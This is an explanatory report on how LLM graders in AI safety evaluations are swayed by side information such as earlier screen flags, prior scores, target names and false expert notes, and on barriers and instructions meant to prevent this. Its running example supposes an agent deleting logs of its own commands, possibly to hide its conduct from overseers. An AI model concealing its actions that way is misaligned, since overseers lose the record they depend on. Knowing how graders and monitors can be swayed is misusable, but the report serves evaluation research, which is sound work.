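# Information barriers and instructions to disregard for AI graders in safety evaluations

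## What an AI grader does and what it may learn about a case

Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations to find out how an AI system behaves, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request, deceives its user, or works around the people who oversee it. One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, more than a team of people can read, so a second language model commonly reads them and decides what happened. This second model is the grader, which much of the literature calls an LLM judge, and the model it grades is the target. The grader's verdict may be a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score on a scale.

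Graders often receive more than the behaviour they are grading. The prompt may also include the result of an earlier screen of the same transcript, the target's name, or a statement of what will happen if the score is low. This extra information can help a grader or mislead it. An evaluator can leave it out, include it and tell the grader to ignore it, or include it and let the grader weigh it.

### What goes in and what depends on the verdict

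Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a built-in grader with a typical prompt. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the prompt contains the question the target received, the target's answer, a criterion for a good answer, and instructions on the form of the verdict. By default, the grader writes out its reasoning and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect. The prompt includes only the original question and the final answer from the conversation unless the evaluator turns on the full chat history. Behaviours such as sycophancy often have no right answer to store with each item, so the evaluator writes the grading rule directly into the prompt template.

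The same template can print any of the item's metadata fields, which may record where the item came from, which batch it ran in, and perhaps an earlier model's assessment of it. A single variable name in the template is enough to put that assessment in the grader's prompt.

Grading an agent involves longer transcripts and more elaborate rules. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an "auditor" model stages a scenario and plays the user, the target responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) came with 36 scoring dimensions, including user deception and self-preservation. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has 38. For each one, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages.

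Researchers sort transcripts by these scores and read the most interesting ones, so a person may never read a run with a low score. Scores also inform decisions about whole models. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In adversarial testing, researchers combine the verdicts into an attack success rate, which they use to compare attacks and defences.

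Petri's judge and Inspect's default grader work from text, so they can learn about a case only what their prompts contain and what they can infer. An evaluator can read the prompt to see exactly what information the grader was given. If a grader also has tools, such as a shell in a copy of the machine the target worked on, it can check facts that the transcript leaves open, which is the reason for giving it tools. It can also find an earlier verdict left in a results folder. Deciding what a grader with tools may learn therefore means considering everything it can reach as well as everything in its prompt.

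### The deleted log directory

Suppose an operator asks an agent on a build server to free disk space before a nightly job. The agent lists the largest directories, finds 31 GB in one that holds logs, deletes it, confirms that the disk now has room, and reports, "Done, 31 GB freed." Some of the deleted files recorded the agent's own earlier commands. The agent does not say in its report which directory it deleted.

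A cheaper model screens every run before the grader sees it, and it has flagged this one as concealment with a confidence of 0.83. The grader must decide whether the agent deleted the logs to hide its conduct from its overseers. The transcript fits both readings, because deleting logs is a common first step when disk space is short, but it also destroys the record an overseer would want.

The screen's flag is side information, which means anything the grader learns about a case beyond the material to be graded and the grading rules. Side information can be relevant, since a flag from a screen that is usually right is evidence about the run. It differs from the graded material because it comes from somewhere other than the behaviour under examination.

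A first-pass flag reaches the grader because evaluation pipelines run in stages, and one stage passes its output to the next. Earlier scores reach it through revision loops, which Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. When an output falls short, the system revises it, and the old score stays in the context when the new version is graded. To reproduce this, Kapetanovic and colleagues added a two-line block to the grader's prompt, giving the attempt number (with a note that this was a revision) and the prior score. In the disk-space case, the operator might send the agent's report back for more detail, and the second grading call would still show the 2 out of 5 that the first version earned.

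The target model's name is usually in the logs, but the judge doesn't always see it. Petri stores the name in each transcript's record, next to the scenario instructions, tags and any earlier judge output. By default, though, it gives the judge a formatted view of the conversation from the target's side rather than the full record. Other tools do show the judge the name. For example, the documentation of LangWatch, a vendor of testing software for agents, includes a sample trace for a judge to read, with a line naming the model behind a call. The judge may also learn the name indirectly, through the auditor. In Meridian Labs' version of Petri, the template for the auditor's prompt has a slot for the target's name, and whatever the auditor then writes to the target becomes part of the transcript.

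A grader can see a target's past record ("this model hid its actions in 4 of its last 50 runs") only if someone writes it into the prompt, the grader keeps notes from case to case, or the grader can query a results database. The experimental condition is easier to reveal by accident. In an experiment that compares a normal model with one that researchers have trained to conceal, the condition may appear in a file name or a tag. Scenario instructions can have the same effect, because they often state which behaviour the auditor should try to bring out. Since version 3.0.8, Meridian Labs' software adds those instructions to the transcript, and a judge that could see them would read what the scenario's author was looking for before it read what the target did.

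A grader may also learn what its verdict will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, put this information in a single sentence of the grader's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the case. One version stated that low scores would lead to the target's retraining, another that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and a third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. An engineer who only wants to explain what the evaluation is for could easily write a similar sentence.

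### One case, three inputs

An information barrier keeps a piece of side information out of the grader's input and tools. An instruction to disregard tells the grader to ignore side information that remains in its input. In the disk-space case, the evaluator's choice between them changes only two lines. The operator's request, the transcript and the rule for concealment stay the same word for word.

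| Arrangement | Line about the screen | Line on how to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | none | none |
| Instruction to disregard | "Earlier screen: concealment (0.83)" | "If a result from an earlier screen appears, ignore it." |
| Neither | "Earlier screen: concealment (0.83)" | none |

The verdict that the grader gives when the side information is absent is the blind verdict. The verdict that the same grader gives on the same case when the side information is present is the exposed verdict. Write *x* for the case and the grading rules, *s* for the side information, *d* for the instruction to disregard, and *G* for the grader's verdict, with 1 for concealment and 0 for no concealment. Two differences then matter:

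- exposure effect = *G*(*x*, *s*) − *G*(*x*)
- residual effect = *G*(*x*, *s*, *d*) − *G*(*x*, *d*)

The exposure effect is what the flag does when nobody tells the grader to ignore it. The residual effect is what the flag still does when somebody has. The instruction appears on both sides of the second subtraction because the sentence could make a grader stricter or more lenient by itself, even with no flag in sight. (This is why the instruction in the table begins with "if": the same wording has to make sense in a prompt that contains no flag.)

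A grader can return different verdicts on identical input, so in practice *G* is an average over repeated runs. If the grader finds concealment in 6 of 20 blind runs and 13 of 20 exposed runs, the exposure effect on this case is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35.

Neither difference shows whether the exposed verdict is better, because that depends on what the agent was doing. A change from a blind "no concealment" to an exposed "concealment" is a harmful flip if the agent was only clearing space, since a correct verdict has become wrong, but a helpful flip if the agent was covering its tracks. Over a large set of cases, flips in opposite directions can cancel and leave an average effect near zero even though many verdicts have changed, so an evaluator has to count flips as well as measure the average effect.

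### Why a grader can be its own control

This comparison is impossible with human assessors. A person who has read the flag cannot then grade the case without knowing about it, and a person who grades the case blind and then again with the flag remembers the first answer. Researchers who study people therefore compare groups, which can show that flags sway assessors in general but not whether a flag swayed a particular assessor on a particular case. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that with a model, by contrast, an experimenter can hold everything in the prompt constant except the one potentially biasing fact, and so measure bias in a single decision. They ran two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with race and gender in the text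 and with both removed.

Gupta and colleagues designed their study of consequences the same way. They fixed 1,520 responses before grading began and had three graders judge each one under four system prompts, one of them neutral, for 18,240 judgments in all. Because the responses never change, any difference in judgments between the neutral prompt and another must come from the added sentence or from chance.

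The comparison is valid only if both runs use the same version of the model and each starts in a fresh context, with no memory of the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a replacement judge can rank the same items in a different order, which no overall correction of the scores will undo. If the provider updates the model between the blind run and the exposed run, the comparison will mix the effect of the flag with the effect of the update.

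Chance variation is harder to remove. The grader in Inspect uses the provider's settings by default, and these often include some randomness. UK AISI recommends a temperature of zero (the setting that makes a model choose the most likely next word) where the model accepts it, but warns that this does not always make runs agree. Some models do not accept this setting while they reason. The dependable remedy is to repeat each run, both blind and exposed.

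### How reliable graders are before any side information

The significance of an exposure effect of a few percentage points depends on whether blind verdicts are nearly always right or close to guesses. Audits of safety graders conducted in 2025 and 2026 give a rough estimate of that accuracy, which depends heavily on which cases the auditors chose.

The most favourable figures come from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), which tested four open safety judges on 100 model responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators. Accuracy ranged from 0.70 for ShieldGemma to 0.93 for WildGuard. Another model then rewrote the responses in different styles, and human annotators confirmed that the labels still held. Some judges missed more harmful responses when these were rewritten as stories. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the judge from HarmBench, a standard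 set of harmful requests, but barely changed for Llama Guard. There were only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench judge went from 6 misses to 18, and the exact size of the increase deserves little weight.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general-purpose models which of two responses was safer. The models matched the majority of three trained annotators 62% to 71% of the time. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy almost every time. That test is artificial, and when the researchers added the apology to one side of a comparison between two real models, the win rate moved by at most 15 points. When they reran identical comparisons at temperature zero, between 0% and 5.7% of the votes changed, depending on the grader. So for some graders,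 a difference between one verdict made with side information and one made without it is weak evidence that the information had an effect.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four target models under five methods of eliciting harm. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing scores 50%, four safety judges mostly scored between 50% and 60%. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge scored 45% on one model's responses and 58% on another's. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee accuracy, since they were nearly unanimous and wrong on some behaviours.

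To reduce labelling, the researchers measured these numbers only on responses that a first judge had already scored as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy over all responses would surely be higher. But for a second-stage grader that also receives only flagged runs, like the one in the disk-space case, the low figures may be a closer guide than the 0.93 that WildGuard reached on a mixed set.

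The main judges in all three audits date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better, but some of the variation has persisted. When Anthropic ran the same judge twice over Petri transcripts in preliminary tests in 2025, the scores from the two runs typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Graders can also fail by ignoring information that should count, not only by yielding to information that should not. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general and specialised judges and found them generally unlikely to revise an evaluation when the context, or the definition of safety they had to apply, differed from their existing assumptions.

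## Three positions on what a grader should see

A grader needs the case and the grading rules. Researchers disagree about whether to withhold the other information in a pipeline, include it and tell the grader to ignore it, or include it and require the grader to test it. An evaluator can use different policies for different information, such as leaving the target's name out of the prompt but including the screen's flag.

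### Keep it out

The case for withholding information starts from the difficulty of disregarding something one already knows. Christian and Mazor grant that more information usually makes for better decisions, but they focus on exceptions, such as an employer who should weigh a candidate's skills and ignore the candidate's accent. They appeal to the blindfolded figure of Justice and to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people can choose fairly only if they do not know their own ethnicity, gender or talents. Someone who already knows a fact has to estimate what they would have decided without it, and people do this badly even when researchers give them an incentive to do it well. A language model told to disregard a fact has to make the same estimate. If a barrier keeps the fact out of the prompt, the fact cannot influence the answer, so its effect is zero "by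 construction", as Christian and Mazor put it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues reach the same policy by considering pipelines, whose builders often assume that each judgment is independent of earlier ones. Suppose the grader in the disk-space case returns "concealment", as the screen did. If the grader never saw the screen's flag, its verdict corroborates the screen's, because it comes from a separate reading of the transcript. If the grader did see the flag, it may have reached the same verdict on its own or simply followed the flag, and someone who looks only at the two verdicts cannot tell which. A grader that copied every flag would add no information, yet its log would look like a long run of confirmations. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore call leaving out irrelevant metadata "the direct safeguard when workflow design permits it".

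Their argument is strongest for irrelevant information and weaker for a flag from a reasonably accurate screen. In their main experiment, they drew the prior scores at random, so the scores contained no information about the answers. They also note that seeing an earlier score can improve calibration among human raters whose individual ratings are noisy.

Withholding information also keeps comparisons from becoming circular. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compared vision-language models with people on how well they read mental states into short clips. A jury of language models scored the descriptions of the clips. For each clip, the jury's prompt included the mean score of a group of people in the original study, and the researchers compared the jury's scores with those means. After auditing the prompt, they judged the comparison partly circular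 and reran the scoring without the means. They did not object to the prompt's label for the type of clip, which followed the original protocol for human raters.

Showing graders a target's record can create a similar feedback loop. Suppose a grader reads that "this model hid its actions in 4 of its last 50 runs" and becomes more likely to find concealment in the next run. If it does, the next grader sees a record of 5 out of 51. Over time, the record would partly reflect its own effect on graders.

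A barrier is also easier to check than an instruction. Reading the prompt usually shows whether information was withheld, but finding out whether a model obeys an instruction takes an experiment. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a protocol that lets outsiders check the barrier even if they don't trust the evaluator. The protocol reveals which models wrote the answers only after graders have scored them and software has cryptographically locked the scores on a blockchain, so nobody can change a score after learning which model it helps.

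None of this requires depriving the grader of information it needs. Apollo Research (2026) assembled 2,904 agent transcripts for judges to grade, using a model to plant failures such as exposed credentials. Each judge received the whole transcript and a rubric for one type of failure, but was not told what the model had planted, where, or how severe it was meant to be. Hardly anyone would object to that arrangement, because the judge gets the rubric but not the answer key. It is harder to decide whether a judge should see a flag that may be wrong, since such a flag is neither a rubric nor an answer key.

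### Leave it in and tell the grader to ignore it

The fullest defence of adding a sentence to the prompt comes from outside safety evaluation. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) surveys remedies for biased model judgments and concludes that they either suit only certain biases or need long inputs and outputs. For example, a common remedy for a model's preference for the first option is to ask the same question several times with the options shuffled, which multiplies the number of calls and does nothing about other biases.

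Sumita and colleagues proposed a reminder borrowed from crowdsourcing, where annotators are warned about their own biases before they start work. The version for a language model is "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias," and the evaluator can replace "order bias" with the name of another bias. The model answers only once and does not have to explain its answer, and the reminder works with any question format.

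Their list of biases also suggests a better argument for instructions than how little effort they take. Two of the six biases they tested concern the order and length of the answers. No barrier could hide either from the grader, because two answers have to appear in some order and shortening an answer changes it.

Agent transcripts can contain side information that is just as hard to remove. Suppose the operator in the disk-space case writes to the agent, "The monitor flagged your clean-up. What did you delete?" and the agent gives a vague answer. The grader would learn of the flag from the operator's message. If the evaluator cuts the message, the grader can't see that the agent was vague in response to a direct question, which may be the best evidence of concealment in the run. The evaluator could replace the message with a neutral one, but then the grader would be reading an exchange that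 never took place. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the message in and instruct the grader to judge the reply and give the monitor's flag no weight.

An instruction to disregard information also leaves it where other people and programs can use it. Attempt numbers and earlier scores are often in a prompt because somebody needs them for tracking, and removing them may mean changing software that another team maintains. The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested told the grader that the metadata were there for tracking and must not influence its judgment. The evaluator can also drop the instruction for particular cases, or narrow it so that the grader may use a flag to find a suspicious step but not to decide what the step means.

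Sumita and colleagues found some evidence that a reminder helps. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers, sometimes after a line such as "80% of people believe that System Star is better". Of the biases they tested, this is the closest to showing a grader an earlier flag. The reminder roughly halved GPT-3.5's tendency to side with the supposed majority and cut GPT-4's by about a third, but it did less for most of the other biases. Both models are several generations old, and they were judging the quality of text, so the result is at best modest support for using a reminder in safety grading.

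Their reminder also differs from an instruction to disregard because it asks for care without specifying what to do with the biasing fact. A grader could therefore comply by overcorrecting. Sumita and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluator has to know in advance which bias to name. A barrier can avoid that problem if the evaluator lists what may enter the prompt, because everything else stays out whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. A barrier that only deletes known fields has the same weakness as the reminder.

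### Show it and make the grader test it

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) states the third position most clearly, though it is mostly about the harm flags do. It studied graders that could use tools to query a database or inspect the files an agent had left behind. A single false note, attributed to an expert, led these graders to reverse correct verdicts, sometimes after they had confirmed the relevant facts themselves. Although this finding could support a barrier, the paper concludes that "the fix is calibration, not censorship", because the same kind of note sometimes led a grader to evidence it would otherwise have missed.

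In one of their cases, an agent had claimed that the film director Ari Aster's list of picks on the website of Criterion, a film distributor, included *Fanny and Alexander*. The site blocked automated visitors, so the grader could not open the list. Without a note, the grader reasoned that the film was a well-known Criterion title and passed the run. With a note that an expert had found the work incomplete, it tried an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list, and correctly failed the run. The note contained no evidence about the film, but it led the grader to look harder and find some.

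The same could happen in the disk-space case. A grader that has a shell and has been told about the flag might check whether the agent opened the log files before deleting them, or whether it skipped an unneeded cache of the same size. If the grader hadn't been told, it might accept the innocent explanation without checking.

This position has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, the flag is evidence in itself, so if the screen is usually right and the transcript is evenly balanced, the flag should decide the verdict. Brown and colleagues hold a stricter version, in which the grader credits an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirms it. The grader uses the flag as a lead but bases its verdict on what it finds. This version is closer to withholding the flag than its slogan makes it sound, because under both policies, a verdict can't rest on the flag alone.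 They differ on whether to point the grader in a direction before it starts.

The wording of a flag affects how many errors a grader reports. When Brown and colleagues told a grader that an expert had found certain errors in a transcript, it reported many more errors than it did without the note. When they said the expert had flagged those errors and told the grader to verify them, the increase was much smaller, though still substantial. An evaluator who wants to show the grader an earlier screen's result should therefore write "an earlier screen flagged possible concealment; check this against the transcript" rather than "this run shows concealment".

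Research on graders that saw too little gives broader support for showing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what judges saw on seven public benchmarks. They found that this mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one test, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to respect. On instruction following and question answering, the revised answers were worse than the originals. The missing material was part of the case itself, so the result does not show that graders need flags or earlier scores. It does show what can happen when an evaluator treats too much as side information and removes something the grader needed. The study does not support showing everything, either, since about a tenth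 of the source material provided almost all of the benefit.

Nobody has yet shown how to carry out the third position reliably. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, including a one-line warning and a checklist that required evidence for every finding. None removed the harm, and the ones that reduced it most also suppressed many of the helpful corrections. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In many of the others, the grader deferred to a note that happened to be right. Brown and colleagues say the central open problem is to build a safeguard that keeps the well-founded corrections and removes the deference. Until one exists, an evaluator who shows the grader the flag exposes it to the flag's influence without a reliable way to calibrate its response.

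### Independence or accuracy

The two camps would still partly disagree if they accepted the same data, because they measure success differently. Christian and Mazor consider only cases where they stipulate that the fair decision is the one made blind, and they judge each remedy by how close it brings the model to its blind answer. Brown and colleagues judge a verdict on task success by whether it matches an independent check of what the agent did. A helpful flip, in which the flag brings the verdict into line with that check, therefore counts as contamination under Christian and Mazor's measure but as a correction under Brown and colleagues'. No experiment can settle which measure to use, since that depends on what the verdict is for.

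If the operator will act on this one verdict, for instance by taking the agent off the build server, accuracy matters most, and there is a good case for including a relevant flag in the prompt. If the verdict is meant to check the screen, or to be one of several that somebody will combine, independence matters more, because a flag that has already influenced the grader would be counted twice. A person or a formula can still weigh the flag alongside the blind verdict afterwards, but that doesn't make up for a search the grader would have made only if it had seen the flag. An evaluator who wants both accuracy and independence can record a blind verdict, then reveal the flag and ask for a second verdict, which requires another call.

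How much each kind of error matters is also a value judgment. A developer deciding whether to release a model may accept several false findings of concealment to catch one real case, and so may tolerate a flag that makes the grader more suspicious. That suspicion doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two models conceals more often, particularly if the screen flags one model more readily than the other.

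### The questions of fact

The rest of the disagreement depends on four questions that experiments can answer, though the answers may differ by grader, task and type of side information.

- How large are exposure effects? Where they are negligible, an evaluator can choose whichever policy is cheapest. They may be large in one part of an evaluation and absent from another. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* reports that revealing who wrote an answer made a negligible difference to scores on factual questions and a significant one on geopolitically sensitive content.

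- Do instructions remove them? The case for instructing depends on a residual effect near zero, and on the sentence not introducing an error of its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues got different answers from the same model: their warning brought the average loss of accuracy to zero on a classification task and failed to reduce the shift in scores on a summarisation task.

- Do barriers hold? An effect is zero by construction only if the information is really absent. A leak is any way in which the grader can learn or infer what a barrier was meant to keep out, and *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* concedes that a grader could in principle recognise an author from the style of the answer. An evaluator who overlooks a leak will treat an exposed verdict as a blind one, which may be worse than knowing about the exposure and allowing for it.

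- What does withholding cost? It costs nothing when the side information is noise, as with a prior score drawn at random. It could cost a good deal when a cheap screen catches the very cases that the grader tends to miss, so the answer depends on how often the flag is right when the blind verdict is wrong, and on whether the grader can make use of it without also following it when it is mistaken.

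## How earlier flags and scores change a grader's verdict

Two studies from 2026 measured how seeing an earlier verdict, in the form of a score, a label or a sentence, changes a grader's own verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave random scores, and later wrong labels, to graders that could only read. Brown and colleagues gave a false sentence to graders that could also check the facts. In both studies, some graders changed enough verdicts to alter decisions, while others hardly changed theirs. Neither study asked graders to assess AI systems for unsafe behaviour, so the figures apply to safety evaluations only by analogy.

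### A random score on an unchanging text

Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment used 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each task, which the researchers described as competent but not exceptional. These answers stayed the same throughout the experiment. Eight graders scored them from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark.

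The researchers varied only the information about earlier rounds in the prompt. One version included none, another included a notice that the answer was a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score to that notice. They drew the earlier score at random from the range below the pass mark, so it was always a failing one, as it would be in a system that sends only failed work back for revision.

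Each grader scored each answer 100 times in each condition at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score. If a grader judges the answer independently of earlier rounds, its average score should be the same in every condition. The table shows how average scores and pass rates changed between the prompt with no metadata and the prompt with all of it.

| Grader | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
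|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

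Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, but the one for Llama 3.3 70B only just does, and a shift of 0.025 on a five-point scale has no practical importance. The two larger Llama models show almost no effect, and the changes in their pass rates are within the margin of error. Size doesn't explain their stability in any simple way, because the 8B model moved least and the 3B model moved a good deal.

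A small change in the average score can matter when a threshold turns scores into decisions. Gemma's average fell by only 0.07 and DeepSeek-R1's by almost four times as much, yet Gemma's pass rate fell more. The size of the drop in pass rate depends on how many scores start just above 4.0. An evaluator who reports only average scores could miss an exposure effect that changes which runs a person reads.

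The results are less general than the large number of verdicts suggests, because repeating the calls shows precisely how these graders score these 20 texts but little about how they would score others. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling tasks instead of calls. Claude's interval is wide because its shift varied a great deal from task to task.

The effect also depended on the kind of work. Averaged over the graders, scores fell by 0.34 on factual questions, 0.32 on summaries and 0.28 on creative writing, but by only 0.05 on code review. The code-review result is weak evidence that the effect would be small in safety evaluations, even though an agent's transcript looks more like code review than like a short story. The result comes from five texts and varied between graders, and Brown and colleagues found large effects on runs in which an agent had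 repaired software.

Scores near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a downward shift by itself. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 pairings of a grader and a task whose average score without metadata was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Fifty of them still fell, and the average fall was 0.23.

The experiment can't show how much of the shift comes from the earlier score. The revision notice alone generally lowered scores less than the full block did, but the full block added an attempt number and changed the layout as well as giving the earlier score. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a matching block with an irrelevant number in it to separate these effects.

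That control matters because graders' verdicts can change with differences in the prompt that shouldn't matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one Claude Sonnet grader score responses from DeepSeek V3 under 12 versions of a grading prompt. The share of responses classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a 24-point difference that is about as large as the biggest fall in pass rate in the table. Across the target models, most of the variation came from rewording prompts without changing their structure or framing.

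### Whether the number itself matters

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. If graders anchor, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9 does.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a creative-writing task, chosen because the effect was strong there. They measured the probability the model gave each digit where it writes its score. Without metadata, the model put 93% on a 5 and 7% on a 4. With the full metadata block, it put almost 100% on a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision notice alone and to 4.36 with the full block.

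They call this pattern threshold-like because the response jumps when the metadata appear and then hardly changes with the number. Llama 3.2 3B showed a faint version of it. The two larger Llama models didn't respond to the metadata on the tasks tested, so we can't infer the shape of the effect from their flat lines.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summarisation task that the researchers used to test remedies in the same paper, where the value of the earlier score accounted for most of the effect. Each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. If the relationship was roughly linear, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.8, while one of 3.9 lowered it by only about 0.05.

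The threshold-like pattern therefore comes from one grader on one selected task, with partial support from a second grader. It still gives evaluators reason to doubt that rounding the earlier score, or replacing it with "did not pass", would remove its influence, because the exact number hardly mattered on the creative-writing task. Every earlier score in the experiment also implied that the work had already failed, and GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to that. These data don't show whether a high earlier score would raise a new one.

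### Wrong labels on real messages

The main experiment used random scores and had no correct answers to compare them with. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip also used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had classified the cases earlier and was right about half the time.

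GPT-4.1 then graded them again. Of the 222 cases the small model got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 (21.62%) when it saw no metadata and 25 (11.26%) when the prompt included the small model's label. With the revision notice alone, it corrected 22.97%, almost the same as with no metadata. This test is the closest either study comes to a real first-pass flag, because the wrong labels were actual mistakes by a working classifier.

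Even without the label, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the small model in 66% of these cases, and the label raised that to 82%. A barrier keeps a grader from copying an earlier verdict, but two models may still misread a case in the same way. Agreement between a screen and a blind grader is therefore weaker confirmation than if their errors were unrelated.

For the 219 cases that the small model had classified correctly, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases fell from 76.26% without metadata to 68.49% with the wrong label. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without metadata, 17 (10.18%) changed to the wrong label in the prompt. The 95% interval for this rate is wide, from about 6% to 15%, because there were only 17 of these harmful flips.

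All the labels shown in this part of the study were wrong, so the results measure the damage that mistaken labels do but can't show whether a grader would do better or worse overall with a screen that is usually right. The results also come from one grader in one commercial domain, and the full block again contained more than the label.

### A false note to graders that can check

A grader that can inspect files or run tests might resist a mistaken flag, since it can find out what happened. Brown and colleagues tested this on about 980 finished agent runs from five datasets. In these runs, agents had changed databases, rearranged files, researched questions on the web, worked in a terminal or fixed software bugs. The grader had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and automatic checks determined the correct answer.

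Brown and colleagues measured how a one-sentence note about an earlier review changes a grader's verdict. Each grader first judged each run three times without the note, and the majority counted as its blind verdict. It then judged the run three more times with the note, which claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. When the blind verdict was correct, the conclusion attributed to the expert was wrong. The note contained no evidence about the run, so a grader that changed its verdict can't have been responding to new facts in the note.

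| Grader | Correct blind verdicts | Reversed after the false note | Lowest and highest rate on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 36% web research, 48% databases |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 6% web research, 48% databases |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 12% software repair, 77% databases |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 3% software repair, 27% web research |

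The first of these graders was almost certainly Opus 4.7, the model named in the paper's methods, results, references and settings, although the introduction and one appendix call it Opus 4.6. The abstract says that the note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, which matches the average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five datasets. The 77% rate for Qwen3-235B is higher, but it is based on only 47 correct verdicts, 36 of which were reversed.

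Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four graders, at 76.3%. Subtracting its harmful flips, and ignoring any verdicts that the note corrected, lowers its accuracy to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6 falls only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Choosing the most accurate grader on clean prompts could therefore mean choosing the one that a mistaken flag affects most.

Sonnet's result may look better than it should, though, because Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in the terminal and software-repair runs, and graders can favour their own model's work. On the other three datasets, where the runs came from various models, the note reversed 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

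Brown and colleagues suggest that graders may be harder to mislead when a decisive test can settle the question. Sonnet and Qwen fit that idea, since they changed their correct verdicts least often on software repair, where tests exist. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit it, because it changed 36% of its correct verdicts on software repair and only 6% on web research, where evidence is often harder to obtain. The researchers didn't measure how easy each dataset was to check, so the explanation is a guess.

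More investigation didn't protect the two Claude graders either. Their flip rates rose somewhat with the number of turns they took, while the other two graders' rates fell. The extra turns may not have caused the rise, since unclear cases may both take longer and be easier for a note to sway. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that asking a grader to work harder will be enough.

Some deference to a confident expert is also reasonable. The graders couldn't know that the expert didn't exist, and a person given the same note might well have doubted their own reading. Kapetanovic and colleagues make a similar point about their random scores, which the prompt presented as genuine. Both experiments show that verdicts depend on earlier verdicts. That dependence matters to an evaluator who wants a second opinion, whether or not it was irrational for the graders to give the earlier verdicts weight.

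### What made the note stronger or weaker

Brown and colleagues used a more sensitive task to compare versions of the note. Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which kinds of error each one contained, from a list of seven or nine. The note named every kind on the list. The researchers took the kinds that Sonnet hadn't marked without a note and calculated what percentage of them it marked with the note. A result of 0% means the note had no effect, and 100% means the grader accepted every error named.

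The biggest difference was between plainly stating that the errors were present, which had an effect of 65%, and asking the grader to check for them, which had an effect of 22%. The effect also varied with the note's supposed source. It was 80% for a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. A tentative claim had an effect of 22%, compared with 62% for a firm one. A note that mentioned a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

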